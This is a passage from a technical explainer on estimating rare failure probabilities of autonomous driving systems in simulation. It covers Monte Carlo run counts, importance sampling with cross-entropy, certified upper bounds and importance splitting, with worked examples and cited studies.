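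At p = 0.01, Huber's method takes about 38,500 runs, only 2.5% more than an engineer who knew p in advance would need. An earlier stopping rule by Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross took about 116,700. Huber's method needs few extra runs to make up for not knowing p, but it still takes 388 million when p is one in a million.

Huber also proves that any method of estimating p to within a given percentage needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/p. A method that could estimate every p to within 10% could also tell apart two failure probabilities that differ by about 20%. Among all tests with given error risks, Wald's sequential test needs the fewest runs on average to make that distinction, and its average grows in proportion to 1/p. The estimation method can't need fewer runs than that test. For an error of 10% at 95% confidence, the resulting lower bound is about 84/p runs, or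 84 million when p is one in a million. The method described above takes 388 million, and Huber thinks the true minimum is close to that higher figure.

Parmentier concludes from the central limit theorem that, with large samples, no estimation method that uses independent runs can be more precise than the bell curve allows.

These limits apply to counting the verdicts of independent runs of an unaltered simulation. Importance sampling and importance splitting change how the runs are generated, and *Safe Start* (2026) notes that in favourable settings the number of runs such methods need depends only logarithmically on p.

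### 771 million simulated crossings

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) ran the many simulations that plain Monte Carlo requires. They wanted a large set of random collisions against which to check a neural network that generates failures. In each simulation, the tested car enters a four-way intersection from the south and meets one other car, which comes from one of the four roads. Both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for choosing acceleration in traffic. The tested car detects the other through a noisy sensor, and the starting positions, speeds and routes vary at random. Each run has 24 time steps.

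| Other car comes from | Simulations | Collisions | Collision rate | Simulations per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 688,000 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 46,200 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,800 |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 |

The south, west and east scenarios each produced just over 1,000 collisions, so their collision rates are about equally precise, with relative errors near 3%. But the south scenario took 64 times as many runs as the east one because its collisions are 64 times rarer, which illustrates the 1/p growth. The south scenario used 92% of all the simulations, and its exact 95% interval is about 1.37 to 1.55 collisions per million runs.

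The whole campaign took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster, at about 425 runs per second. The simulator could run this fast because it moves two simple vehicles through 24 steps and renders no camera images. The measured failure rates do not apply to real cars, because Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to produce "a reasonable failure rate". Without that adjustment, collisions could have been too rare to collect even at this speed.

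### The same counts on a slow simulator

Driving software that fails less often takes more simulations to measure, and commercial software also needs a more detailed simulator. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a highway scenario where another vehicle cuts in, with random errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. They ran 2,000 plain Monte Carlo simulations in 26 hours and 14 minutes, about 47 seconds each, and saw no collision. This shows only that the failure probability in this scenario is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. In the same study, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of its runs, a rate that 2,000 runs would measure to within about two percentage points.

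The next table converts the run counts for a failure probability of one in a million into computing time. It assumes 47 seconds per run, one run at a time on each machine, no time lost dividing the work, and Warner and colleagues' figure of $1.20 per hour for a cloud machine with one graphics processor.

| Goal (95% confidence) | Runs | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
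| Below the limit, no failure seen | 3.0 million | 4.5 years | 39 hours | $47,000 |
| Wald's test, 0.5 against 1 per million (average at 0.5) | 17 million | 26 years | 9 days | $270,000 |
| Estimate within 10% | 384 million | 575 years | 7 months | $6 million |
| Margin of 10⁻⁷ by the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 280 million years | 280,000 years | $2.9 trillion |

A large company could run the test with no failures, and perhaps Wald's test, for one scenario and one software version. Seven months is too long to wait for an estimate if the software changes every few weeks, and a driving system must handle far more than one scenario. Longer or more detailed runs would increase every figure in proportion to the time per run. QuantiVA's runs took about two minutes each, which would multiply the times by about 2.5. A failure rate of one in a million per run is not an especially strict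 target, because a car may meet a vehicle cutting in many times a day.

### Counting miles instead of runs

Before simulation became the usual answer, engineers asked the same question about test driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked it out for the United States, where human drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal injuries per 100 million miles. Treat each mile as a run, and the zero-failure formula gives

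ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that an autonomous fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Fleets have grown a great deal since then, but they still face the same statistical obstacle as simulation. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

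## How does importance sampling reduce the number of simulations?

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, nearly all runs end without a failure. In importance sampling, engineers alter the simulation so that failures are common, for example by making sensor errors larger than real ones, and then correct the failure count. A failing run that comes up a thousand times as often in the altered simulation as in the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

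### Why the weighted count is right

Let x stand for all the random inputs of one run and f(x) for their probability density in the original simulation. Let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of I(x) under the original density:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

The engineer picks a second density g, the proposal distribution, then multiplies and divides by it:

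p = ∫ I(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · g(x) dx.

The integral hasn't changed, but it is now an average over runs drawn from g, in which each failing run counts for w(x) = f(x)/g(x). This weight is the likelihood ratio. With N runs from the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly p for any N. This requires g(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur. If the proposal can't produce some kind of failure, the estimate leaves out that failure's probability, however many simulations are run. The engineer also has to calculate f(x)/g(x) for every failing run, so the random inputs must have known distributions.

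An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single experiment. Its relative error is

relative error = √((E[I w²]/p² − 1)/N),

where E[I w²] is the average, over runs from the proposal, of the squared weight, with safe runs counting as zero. If g is the same as f, every weight is 1 and this becomes the plain Monte Carlo formula. A good proposal makes E[I w²] small, and the smallest value it can take is p².

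### The ideal proposal

The proposal that reaches this minimum is the original distribution restricted to failing runs, g*(x) = I(x) f(x)/p. Every run drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly p, so one run gives p exactly. But *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) points out that the formula contains p, the probability the engineer is trying to estimate. Sampling from g* also requires knowing which inputs lead to failure.

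Engineers therefore look for a proposal that resembles g*. In *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking*, Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2016) require that failures be frequent under the proposal and that the mix of failing runs be close to the mix in the original simulation. A proposal that produces many failures of an atypical kind meets only the first requirement, and they warn that it can give an estimate that is too low with a confidence that is too high.

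### A sensor-noise example

Suppose a car fails exactly when one sensor error exceeds 4.753 standard deviations, and the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0. The failure probability is then one in a million, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 100 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Take as the proposal a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 4.753. Half of its runs fail. The weight of a run with error x is

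w(x) = exp(c²/2 − cx), with c = 4.753.

A run that only just fails has a weight of about 12 millionths. The weight falls to about 4 millionths at an error of 5.0 and 0.36 millionths at 5.5, because the proposal raises the probability of larger errors by a larger factor. The average weight over all runs, counting the safe half as zero, is one millionth.

For this proposal, E[I w²] equals exp(c²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2c. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula. Here E[I w²] is 6.39 × 10⁻¹², or 6.39 times p². A relative error of 10% therefore requires (6.39 − 1)/0.01, or about 540 runs, and plain Monte Carlo requires 185,000 times as many. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% requires about 2,070 runs instead of 384 million.

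The reduction grows as failures get rarer. If the threshold is 5.998, where the failure probability is one in a billion, the number of importance-sampling runs rises only to about 690, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 billion.

Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) list an even better proposal, which starts at the threshold and adds an exponentially distributed excess, here with a mean of 1/4.753. Every run fails, and the weights are so nearly equal that the estimate from a single run has a relative error of about 8%. The proposal works this well because the example specifies exactly where failures begin, which nobody knows for real driving software.

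### The cross-entropy method

When engineers don't know where the failures are, an algorithm can learn a proposal from the runs themselves. The cross-entropy method, which grew out of a 1997 algorithm by Reuven Rubinstein, starts with a family of distributions that have adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean. It then runs a loop:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current proposal.
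2. Keep the failing runs and calculate the weight of each.
3. Refit the proposal to the kept runs, counting each by its weight. For a normal distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of the kept inputs.
4. Repeat until the proposal settles, then draw a fresh batch from it and compute the weighted estimate.

The weights in step 3 stop the proposal from drifting towards whatever the last proposal happened to exaggerate. They make the refit pick the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler distance, which de Boer and colleagues also call the cross-entropy. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of runs needed grows roughly as e to the power of this distance. The original distribution lies at a distance of ln(1/p) from the ideal proposal, which gives the 1/p growth of plain Monte Carlo. In the sensor-noise example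 that distance is 13.8, and the normal distribution centred on 4.753 reduces it to 1.6.

The loop can't start if no run fails, because the new mean is then zero divided by zero. With a failure probability of one in a million, a first batch of 1,000 runs contains no failure 99.9% of the time. The algorithm therefore starts with a looser threshold. It ranks the runs by how close they came to failure, for instance by their robustness, and treats the most dangerous 10% as failures. Refitting the proposal to those runs makes dangerous runs more likely, so the next batch gets closer to failure, and the threshold tightens until it reaches the real one. The table follows this procedure on the sensor-noise example, with batches so large that random variation is negligible.

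| Round | Mean of the proposal | Temporary threshold | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.753 (the real one) | 4.95 |

The final proposal, centred on 4.95, again needs about 540 runs for a relative error of 10%. The four learning rounds take a few thousand more runs.

De Boer and colleagues tested the method on a small network whose five links have random lengths, estimating the probability that the shortest route across it is at least 2 units long. Five rounds of 1,000 runs raised the threshold to 2, and a final batch of 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million runs for the same precision, about 950 times as many. The algorithm also identified which inputs matter, raising the average length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69 but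 barely changing that of the third, which hardly affects the shortest route.

Legay and colleagues, whose tool Plasma Lab includes a version of the method, suggest that the algorithm can instead start by trying random parameters until some runs fail. This could work because good parameters may be common even when failures are rare.

### Failures on the other side

If the car also fails when the sensor error is below −4.753, the true failure probability is two in a million, but the proposal centred on +4.753 still gives an estimate of about one in a million. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.9 to 1.1 per million after 2,070 runs and 0.98 to 1.02 per million after 50,000, so more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

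The estimate is still unbiased. The proposal produces an error below −4.753 about once in 10²¹ runs, and such a run has a weight of at least 5 × 10¹⁴, which compensates for its rarity in theory, but nobody will ever see one in practice. The true relative error of this proposal falls to 10% only after about 8 × 10²² runs, while plain Monte Carlo would need 50 million.

The estimate can be too low by much more than a factor of two. If the second threshold were at −4 instead, negative errors would cause about 97% of all failures, and the estimate would be 33 times too low. Arief and colleagues prove that when the second threshold is less than three times as far from zero as the first, an experiment of reasonable size will very probably produce a wrong estimate with a small measured relative error.

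Cross-entropy can cause this problem by itself. Owen applied it to two independent normal inputs, with a failure whenever the larger one exceeds 6. The proposal moved towards large values of only one input, and the estimate was about half the true probability. Delecki and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the estimates were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little that repeating the experiment would not have suggested a problem.

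The obvious remedy is to sample from a mixture with one component for each group of failures. In the two-sided example, half the runs could come from a normal distribution centred on +4.753 and half from one centred on −4.753, and 540 runs would again be enough. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain that the components belong at the dominating points, each of which is the most likely failing input in its own region. But the engineer has to know how many dominating points there are. Arief and colleagues tested a failure region that surrounds the safe inputs in five dimensions and has a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy estimates with 25, 50 and 75 components all had misleadingly small relative errors and were too low, though adding components narrowed the gap.

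*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) proposes drawing some of the runs from the original distribution to limit the harm from a bad proposal distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the two-sided example, this cuts the number of runs needed for a true relative error of 10% from 8 × 10²² to about 250 million. That is still five times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. An experiment with 540 runs would still give half the true value, with no sign of the error, because negative failures would turn up only once in ten million runs.

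### Long runs and uneven weights

A driving simulation has many random inputs. It may draw a new sensor error at every time step, and the weight of a run is then a product of one ratio per step. These products differ greatly between runs. As the runs get longer, the largest weight approaches 100% of the total, and the estimate effectively rests on a single run. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) calls this weight degeneracy.

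Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the average squared weight after T steps in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. If the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, it equals the average squared ratio for one step, raised to the power T. For example, if the proposal shifts a normal input by half a standard deviation, the one-step average is e^0.25, or 1.28, and the average squared weight after 100 steps is 72 billion.

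Only the weights of failing runs enter the estimate, so length alone doesn't ruin it. Suppose a car fails when the sum of 100 independent sensor errors is more than 4.753 standard deviations above its mean. A proposal that shifts every error by 0.475 standard deviations still needs only 540 runs for a relative error of 10%, because the weight depends only on the sum, and all failing runs have a large sum. The estimate gets worse when the proposal shifts inputs that don't affect the failure. If we add 100 irrelevant inputs to the original one-error example and shift each by half a standard deviation, the number of runs needed for the same relative error rises from 540 to 4.6 × 10¹³.

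Small mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid, because a mean fitted to 100 kept runs is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations through chance alone. Errors of that size raise the run count to about 1,600 with 100 irrelevant inputs, which is harmless, but to 14 million with 1,000.

Engineers can detect degeneracy by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. Owen gives the example of estimating how often a software project takes more than 70 days, when it has ten tasks of random duration and takes 18 days on average. When he made all ten tasks four times as long on average, 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that would normally determine the finishing date. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was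 about 7,470, and the estimate, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, had a relative error of about 1%. Its variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo.

*Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) recommends treating uneven weights as a sign that the experiment needs more runs or a different proposal. A proposal that misses a group of failures does not produce this sign, because the weights of the failures that do occur look normal. The paper also notes that when a proposal over-represents one type of failing run, engineers can underestimate both the failure probability and the variance, so the variance may not warn them of the error.

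Delecki and colleagues reduce degeneracy by letting the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation. At each time step, a neural network uses the state to set the mean and spread of the next disturbance, so it can leave the distribution of disturbances unchanged until a disturbance would affect the outcome. Their hardest test was a system that keeps an F-16 from flying into the ground, with six disturbances at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 random inputs. Cross-entropy with a proposal that ignored the state overestimated the failure probability by 63% on average, and its results varied widely between trials. The state-dependent proposal overestimated it by 6% on average. The reference value came from ten million plain Monte Carlo runs and has a relative error of about 4%, so the remaining difference means little. On the pendulum, the state-dependent proposal found falls in both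 directions and underestimated the failure probability by 4%.

### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Better proposals make an experiment less likely to miss failures, but it still can. In 2021, Arief and colleagues instead replaced the unknown failure region with a larger region that certainly contains it, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of the larger region. This estimate may be higher than the true failure probability, but a missed group of failures can't make it too low.

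To find such a region, they assume orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a combination of inputs makes the system fail, any combination at least as extreme in every input does too. So if the system survives a combination, it also survives every less extreme one. The method has four steps.

1. Run the simulator on a first batch of inputs, which can come from cross-entropy or any other search, and label each run safe or failing.
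2. Mark as safe every input that is no more extreme than some safe run. Count everything else as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate failing from safe inputs, then adjust its cut-off until every input it classes as safe lies inside the region marked as safe in step 2.
4. Find all the dominating points of the network's failure region with an optimisation solver, put a mixture component at each, and estimate the region's probability by importance sampling.

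The neural network makes the method more efficient. The boundary from step 2 is jagged and can have thousands of dominating points, most of which the network smooths away. In one test, it reduced them from 5,644 to 42. The solver can find all the remaining points because the network, unlike a driving simulator, consists of linear pieces. Step 4 also needs no further simulator runs, because the network classifies which samples are failures.

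In the sensor-noise example, suppose the largest error that the car survived in the first batch was 4.6. Every error above 4.6 counts as a possible failure, and the upper bound is 2.1 in a million, about twice the true value. If the car also fails below −4.753, but the first batch contained no error below −3, every error below −3 counts as a possible failure too, and the upper bound rises to about 1,350 in a million. That bound is correct but almost useless, though the engineer can see from it that the search has neglected negative errors. If cross-entropy had also missed the negative failures, it would have given an estimate of one in a million with high apparent confidence.

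The guarantee limits the chance that the result falls below p by more than a chosen percentage, and the number of runs it requires grows only as a power of log(1/p). The guarantee does not limit how far the result can be above p. In a test on a ten-step random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. In a two-dimensional test with failure probabilities as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, the bounds always contained the true value, while cross-entropy with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, even though their apparent relative error was mostly below 5%.

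The guarantee applies to a car only if its assumptions hold. The engineer must know the distribution of the random inputs, and that distribution must have light tails, meaning extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution. Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. It is plausible for a simple controller following another car, where harder braking ahead is always more dangerous, and plots from Arief and colleagues' car-following test are consistent with it. But Li and colleagues found that five of eight open driving systems could pass a hard test and fail an easier one, which is close to what monotonicity rules out. If the assumption is false, a failure can lie inside the region marked as safe, and the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

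### Searches and bounds since 2021

Several recent methods aim to miss fewer failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses heavy-tailed proposals, which reach distant failures in fewer rounds. Its test problem has three failure regions, and adaptive methods can easily overlook the third as failures get rarer. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines adaptive importance sampling with a series of intermediate events that are less rare than failure, to handle several failure regions and many inputs at once. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) replaces the ideal proposal with a smoother version, because the ideal one can be too concentrated to sample from when there are many inputs.

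Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, returned to guaranteed upper bounds and dropped the monotonicity assumption. They draw part of the runs from the original distribution, as Hesterberg suggested, so that no weight can exceed a known maximum W. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

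where V is the variance of the weighted results. (Their theorem, as printed, has the last term under the square root, but the proof has it outside.) The bound holds even if the proposal misses a group of failures, because the last term allows for failures that haven't appeared.

In tests on a braking scenario with a failure probability of about 0.8%, the importance-sampling bound approached the true value much faster than a bound from plain Monte Carlo. The gain was smaller on a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 1.37%. After a million runs, the importance-sampling bound was 1.38% and the plain Monte Carlo bound was 1.43%.

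Neither failure is rare. Rare failures are harder to bound because W is always at least 1, which makes the formula's last term at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence. Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes at least 8.6 million runs, more than the 3 million that plain Monte Carlo needs when no run fails. A better formula would not remove this obstacle, because if engineers assume nothing about where failures lie, a region with a probability of one in a million could be anywhere, and every proposal that samples some regions more often must sample others less. The 2021 method needs far fewer runs because monotonicity lets engineers infer from a few simulations that whole regions are safe.

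## How does importance splitting reduce the number of simulations?

Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities and changes where the runs start. Engineers save the state of each run that comes closer to failure than most, start new runs from the saved states, and repeat until some runs fail. Each round measures a probability that isn't small, and multiplying these probabilities gives the failure probability.

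### The neutron shield

Legay and colleagues trace the method to early calculations of how much radiation gets through a shield, including a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris. A neutron that enters the shield collides with atoms at random until one absorbs it, and very few neutrons reach the far side.

Suppose that one neutron in a million gets through. Divide the shield into six layers, placed so that a neutron that has reached one boundary has a 10% chance of reaching the next. No neutron can get through without crossing every boundary, so

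p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆ = 0.1⁶ = 0.000001,

where pᵢ is the probability that a neutron that has reached boundary i − 1 also reaches boundary i. Each factor is easy to estimate, because a thousand simulated neutrons produce about a hundred successes.

For a car, the levels could be gaps of 15, 10, 7, 5, 3.5 and 2 metres to the vehicle ahead, where a gap below 2 metres counts as a failure. The fixed-level algorithm then works as follows.

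1. Start n runs. Stop each one when it reaches the first level, or when the scenario ends without reaching it.
2. Divide the number of runs that reached the level by n. This is the estimate of p₁.
3. Save the state of every run that reached the level. Replace each run that fell short with a copy of a saved state, picked at random.
4. Continue all n runs with fresh random numbers until they reach the next level or the scenario ends, and estimate the next factor in the same way.
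5. After the last level, multiply the estimates.

The result is unbiased. If no run reaches some level, the runs have died out and the estimate is zero.

### How precise the product is

Legay and colleagues give a confidence interval for the fixed-level estimate p̂:

[p̂/(1 + zσ/√n), p̂/(1 − zσ/√n)], with σ² ≥ Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ.

Here n is the number of runs per level, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The relative error is σ/√n. With six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, σ² is 6 × 0.9/0.1 = 54, so 1,000 runs per level give a relative error of √(54/1,000), or 23%. For an estimate of one in a million, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.84 per million. With 207 or fewer runs per level, the interval has no upper limit.

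The experiment takes at most 6,000 partial runs, none longer than a full run. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 18.5 million full runs for the same relative error. At the 47 seconds per run that Warner and colleagues measured, 6,000 full-length runs would take 78 hours on one machine, and 18.5 million would take about 28 years.

The last round produces about 100 failures, but they are only as informative as 18.5 independent failures, because many were copied from the same earlier run and share its beginning.

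The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures get rarer. A failure probability of one in a billion needs nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. The same relative error then takes 1,500 runs per level, or 13,500 partial runs in total, compared with 18.5 billion runs for plain Monte Carlo.

More levels make the estimate more precise. The table applies the formula to a failure probability of one in a million, with 1,000 runs per level and the same chance of passing each level. Runs that pass a level continue, so the algorithm starts new simulations only to replace the runs that don't pass.

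| Levels | Chance of passing each | Simulations started | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 2,980 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5,500 | 23% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 8,500 | 16% |
| 60 | 0.79 | 13,100 | 12% |

These figures are the best case, because the sum in the formula is only a lower limit on σ². The sum equals σ² when all the states in which runs arrive at a given level are equally dangerous. In traffic, these states can differ in danger, since one run may reach a gap of 5 metres while the car is braking hard and another while it is still accelerating. An interval calculated from the sum alone is then too narrow.

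### Setting the levels from the runs

It is hard to choose levels in advance so that runs have an equal chance of passing each one. If one level is too far from the one before, no runs reach it, and finding good levels by trial and error uses up simulations. The adaptive algorithm sets the levels as it goes. It needs a score function that measures how close a partial run is to failure.

1. Run n simulations to the end, store every state, and note the highest score that each run reached.
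2. Set the level at the lowest of these scores and discard the run that has it.
3. Pick one of the remaining runs at random, copy it up to the point where it reached the level, and continue the copy from there with fresh random numbers.
4. Multiply the running estimate by the share of runs kept.
5. Repeat until even the lowest-scoring run is a failure.

With 1,000 runs, each round keeps 999 of them and multiplies the estimate by 0.999. Reaching an estimate of one in a million takes about 13,800 rounds, and so about 14,800 simulations including the first 1,000. The relative error is about 12%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 72 million runs for the same precision. Discarding more runs per round, such as the lowest tenth, takes fewer rounds but loses some precision.

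*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased however many runs each round discards, provided the algorithm can draw replacements exactly from the right distribution. Real simulators don't meet this requirement. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) removed this condition for simulations that advance in time steps, and showed that the estimate is unbiased for any score function. The algorithm must handle ties carefully, because several runs in such a simulation can have exactly the same highest score. Legay and colleagues' version keeps only runs that score strictly above the level, so it discards tied runs together.

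### Scoring how close a run is to failure

An ideal score function ranks partial runs by their probability of going on to fail. That probability is unknown, so engineers use a substitute. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards call distance a natural choice in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*. They also require that the score never decreases as a run continues, so the levels above use the smallest gap so far rather than the current gap.

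The smallest gap does not account for speed. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 1 metre per second has ten seconds to react, while a car 15 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second has only one and a half. Time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, correctly ranks the second car as closer to a crash. But it is infinite for a car that follows 3 metres behind another at the same speed, even though light braking by the car ahead could cause a crash. Combining the two measures avoids both mistakes.

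Robustness, the signed distance to violating a formula, gives a score for any property in signal temporal logic. For a rule such as "the gap always stays above 2 metres", it ranks simulations in the same order as the smallest gap so far.

When a failure has no distance to measure, the levels can come from the formula itself. If a failure means standing still for 60 seconds at a green light, the levels can be 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds. If a failure requires several things to go wrong, each one can be a level: a pedestrian steps out, the perception system misses them for a second, and the car brakes too late. *An Effective Heuristic for Adaptive Importance Splitting in Statistical Model Checking* points out that such logical levels can be too coarse and refines them with a heuristic score.

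### What a poor score does

Suppose that the failure probability is one in a million, and that the score is the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead. In half of all failures, the gap shrinks step by step. In the other half, a pedestrian runs out from behind a bus and the car hits them without any earlier sign of danger. The six levels describe the first kind of failure well, but runs of the second kind jump from a low level straight to failure.

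In one experiment in 2,000, a pedestrian collision occurs in the first round of 1,000 runs, and the estimate is about 1,000 per million. The other 1,999 experiments give an estimate of about 0.5 per million, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.92 that excludes the true value. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all experiments equals the true value, but an engineer who runs one experiment will almost certainly get about half that value.

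Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias". When they repeated the algorithm too few times, different score functions gave confidence intervals that did not overlap. The expected value is the same for every score function, so at least one of those intervals must be wrong. Estimating the same probability with two or three quite different scores is therefore worthwhile. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two scores that both leave out pedestrians will give the same wrong answer.

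### Restarting a simulation

Restarting a simulation from an intermediate point requires its complete state at that point. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, stores a checkpoint with everything the simulator needs to continue. For a car, that includes the positions and speeds of all road users and the driving software's memory, such as the objects it is tracking and its current plan. If the software restarts without this memory, it may behave differently, as Apollo did when braking in Li and colleagues' tests.

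The property checker also has a state, which may have to include many past steps when a rule has nested time limits. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) restricts the logic to formulas whose memory use doesn't grow with the time limits. This subset excludes the comfort rule G[0,30] (acceleration > 3 ⇒ F[0,1] acceleration ≤ 3) as written, but allows the equivalent G[0,30] F[0,1] (acceleration ≤ 3).

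If a simulator can't save its state, engineers can replay the run from the beginning with the same random numbers and switch to new ones at the restart point. This works only if the simulator and the driving software behave identically on every replay. Each restart may then take as much computing time as a full run, but 5,500 full runs are still far fewer than 18.5 million.

Splitting also requires some randomness after the restart. If the simulator draws every random number before the run starts and the software is deterministic, all copies of a saved run continue identically, and splitting achieves nothing. Sensor noise drawn at every time step makes the copies diverge, as do other drivers who make random decisions during the run. Subset simulation is an alternative when all the randomness comes at the start. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to the starting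 values of a run that reached the level and rejects changes that take it back below.

Splitting cannot help with the sensor-noise example from the previous section, because a single error above 4.753 standard deviations causes the failure and there is no intermediate state to save. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) notes that splitting can't reliably handle failures that depend on one extreme random value, and points to importance sampling for such cases.

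### Sharing the work among machines

In plain Monte Carlo, each machine sends one bit at the end of a run, indicating whether the run satisfied or violated the property. Importance sampling is almost as easy to divide among machines, since each one only has to send the run's weight as well. Splitting is harder to divide because all the machines have to stop at every level while a central computer counts the successful runs and sends out new starting states.

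The adaptive algorithm is especially hard to distribute across machines. When it replaces one run per round, there is only one new simulation to run at a time, and the central computer has to store every state of every run. Jegourel and colleagues recommend using the adaptive algorithm with a high discard rate to find good levels, then running the fixed-level algorithm on many machines. Their fixed-level version stores only the states in which runs reached the current level, and sends each machine only as many states as it needs to replace runs that fell short.

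Engineers can also run separate experiments on separate machines and average the results, but each experiment has to be large enough. If they divide the 1,000 runs per level in the example above among ten machines, the relative error rises only from about 23% to 26%. With 100 machines and ten runs each, it rises to 68%, because the runs die out in 92% of the experiments. Those experiments have to count as zeros in the average, since discarding them would make the estimate about 13 times too high.

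### Splitting or importance sampling?

When a good proposal is available, importance sampling takes less computation than splitting. Suppose again that a car fails when the sum of 100 sensor errors is more than 4.753 standard deviations above its mean. For a relative error of 10%, importance sampling with the right shift needs 540 runs, while splitting with six ideal levels needs about 32,400 partial runs.

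Splitting works better than importance sampling when runs are long and many of their random inputs don't affect the outcome. In the previous section's example, importance sampling needed 14 million runs with 1,000 irrelevant inputs, because small mistakes in the proposal made the weights uneven. Splitting doesn't use these weights, so irrelevant inputs don't change its precision as long as the score doesn't depend on them.

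Splitting also requires less knowledge of the simulation, because the simulator only has to draw the random inputs, not calculate their probability densities. This matters for traffic models in which other drivers' behaviour comes from code that produces random actions but can't calculate their probabilities.

### Scores that take timing into account

Choosing the score and the levels takes expertise, and Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns argue that this keeps non-experts from using splitting. One way to automate the choice of score is to search backwards from the failure through a formal model of the system and find the smallest number of events that leads from each state to the failure. States that are fewer events from the failure get higher scores.

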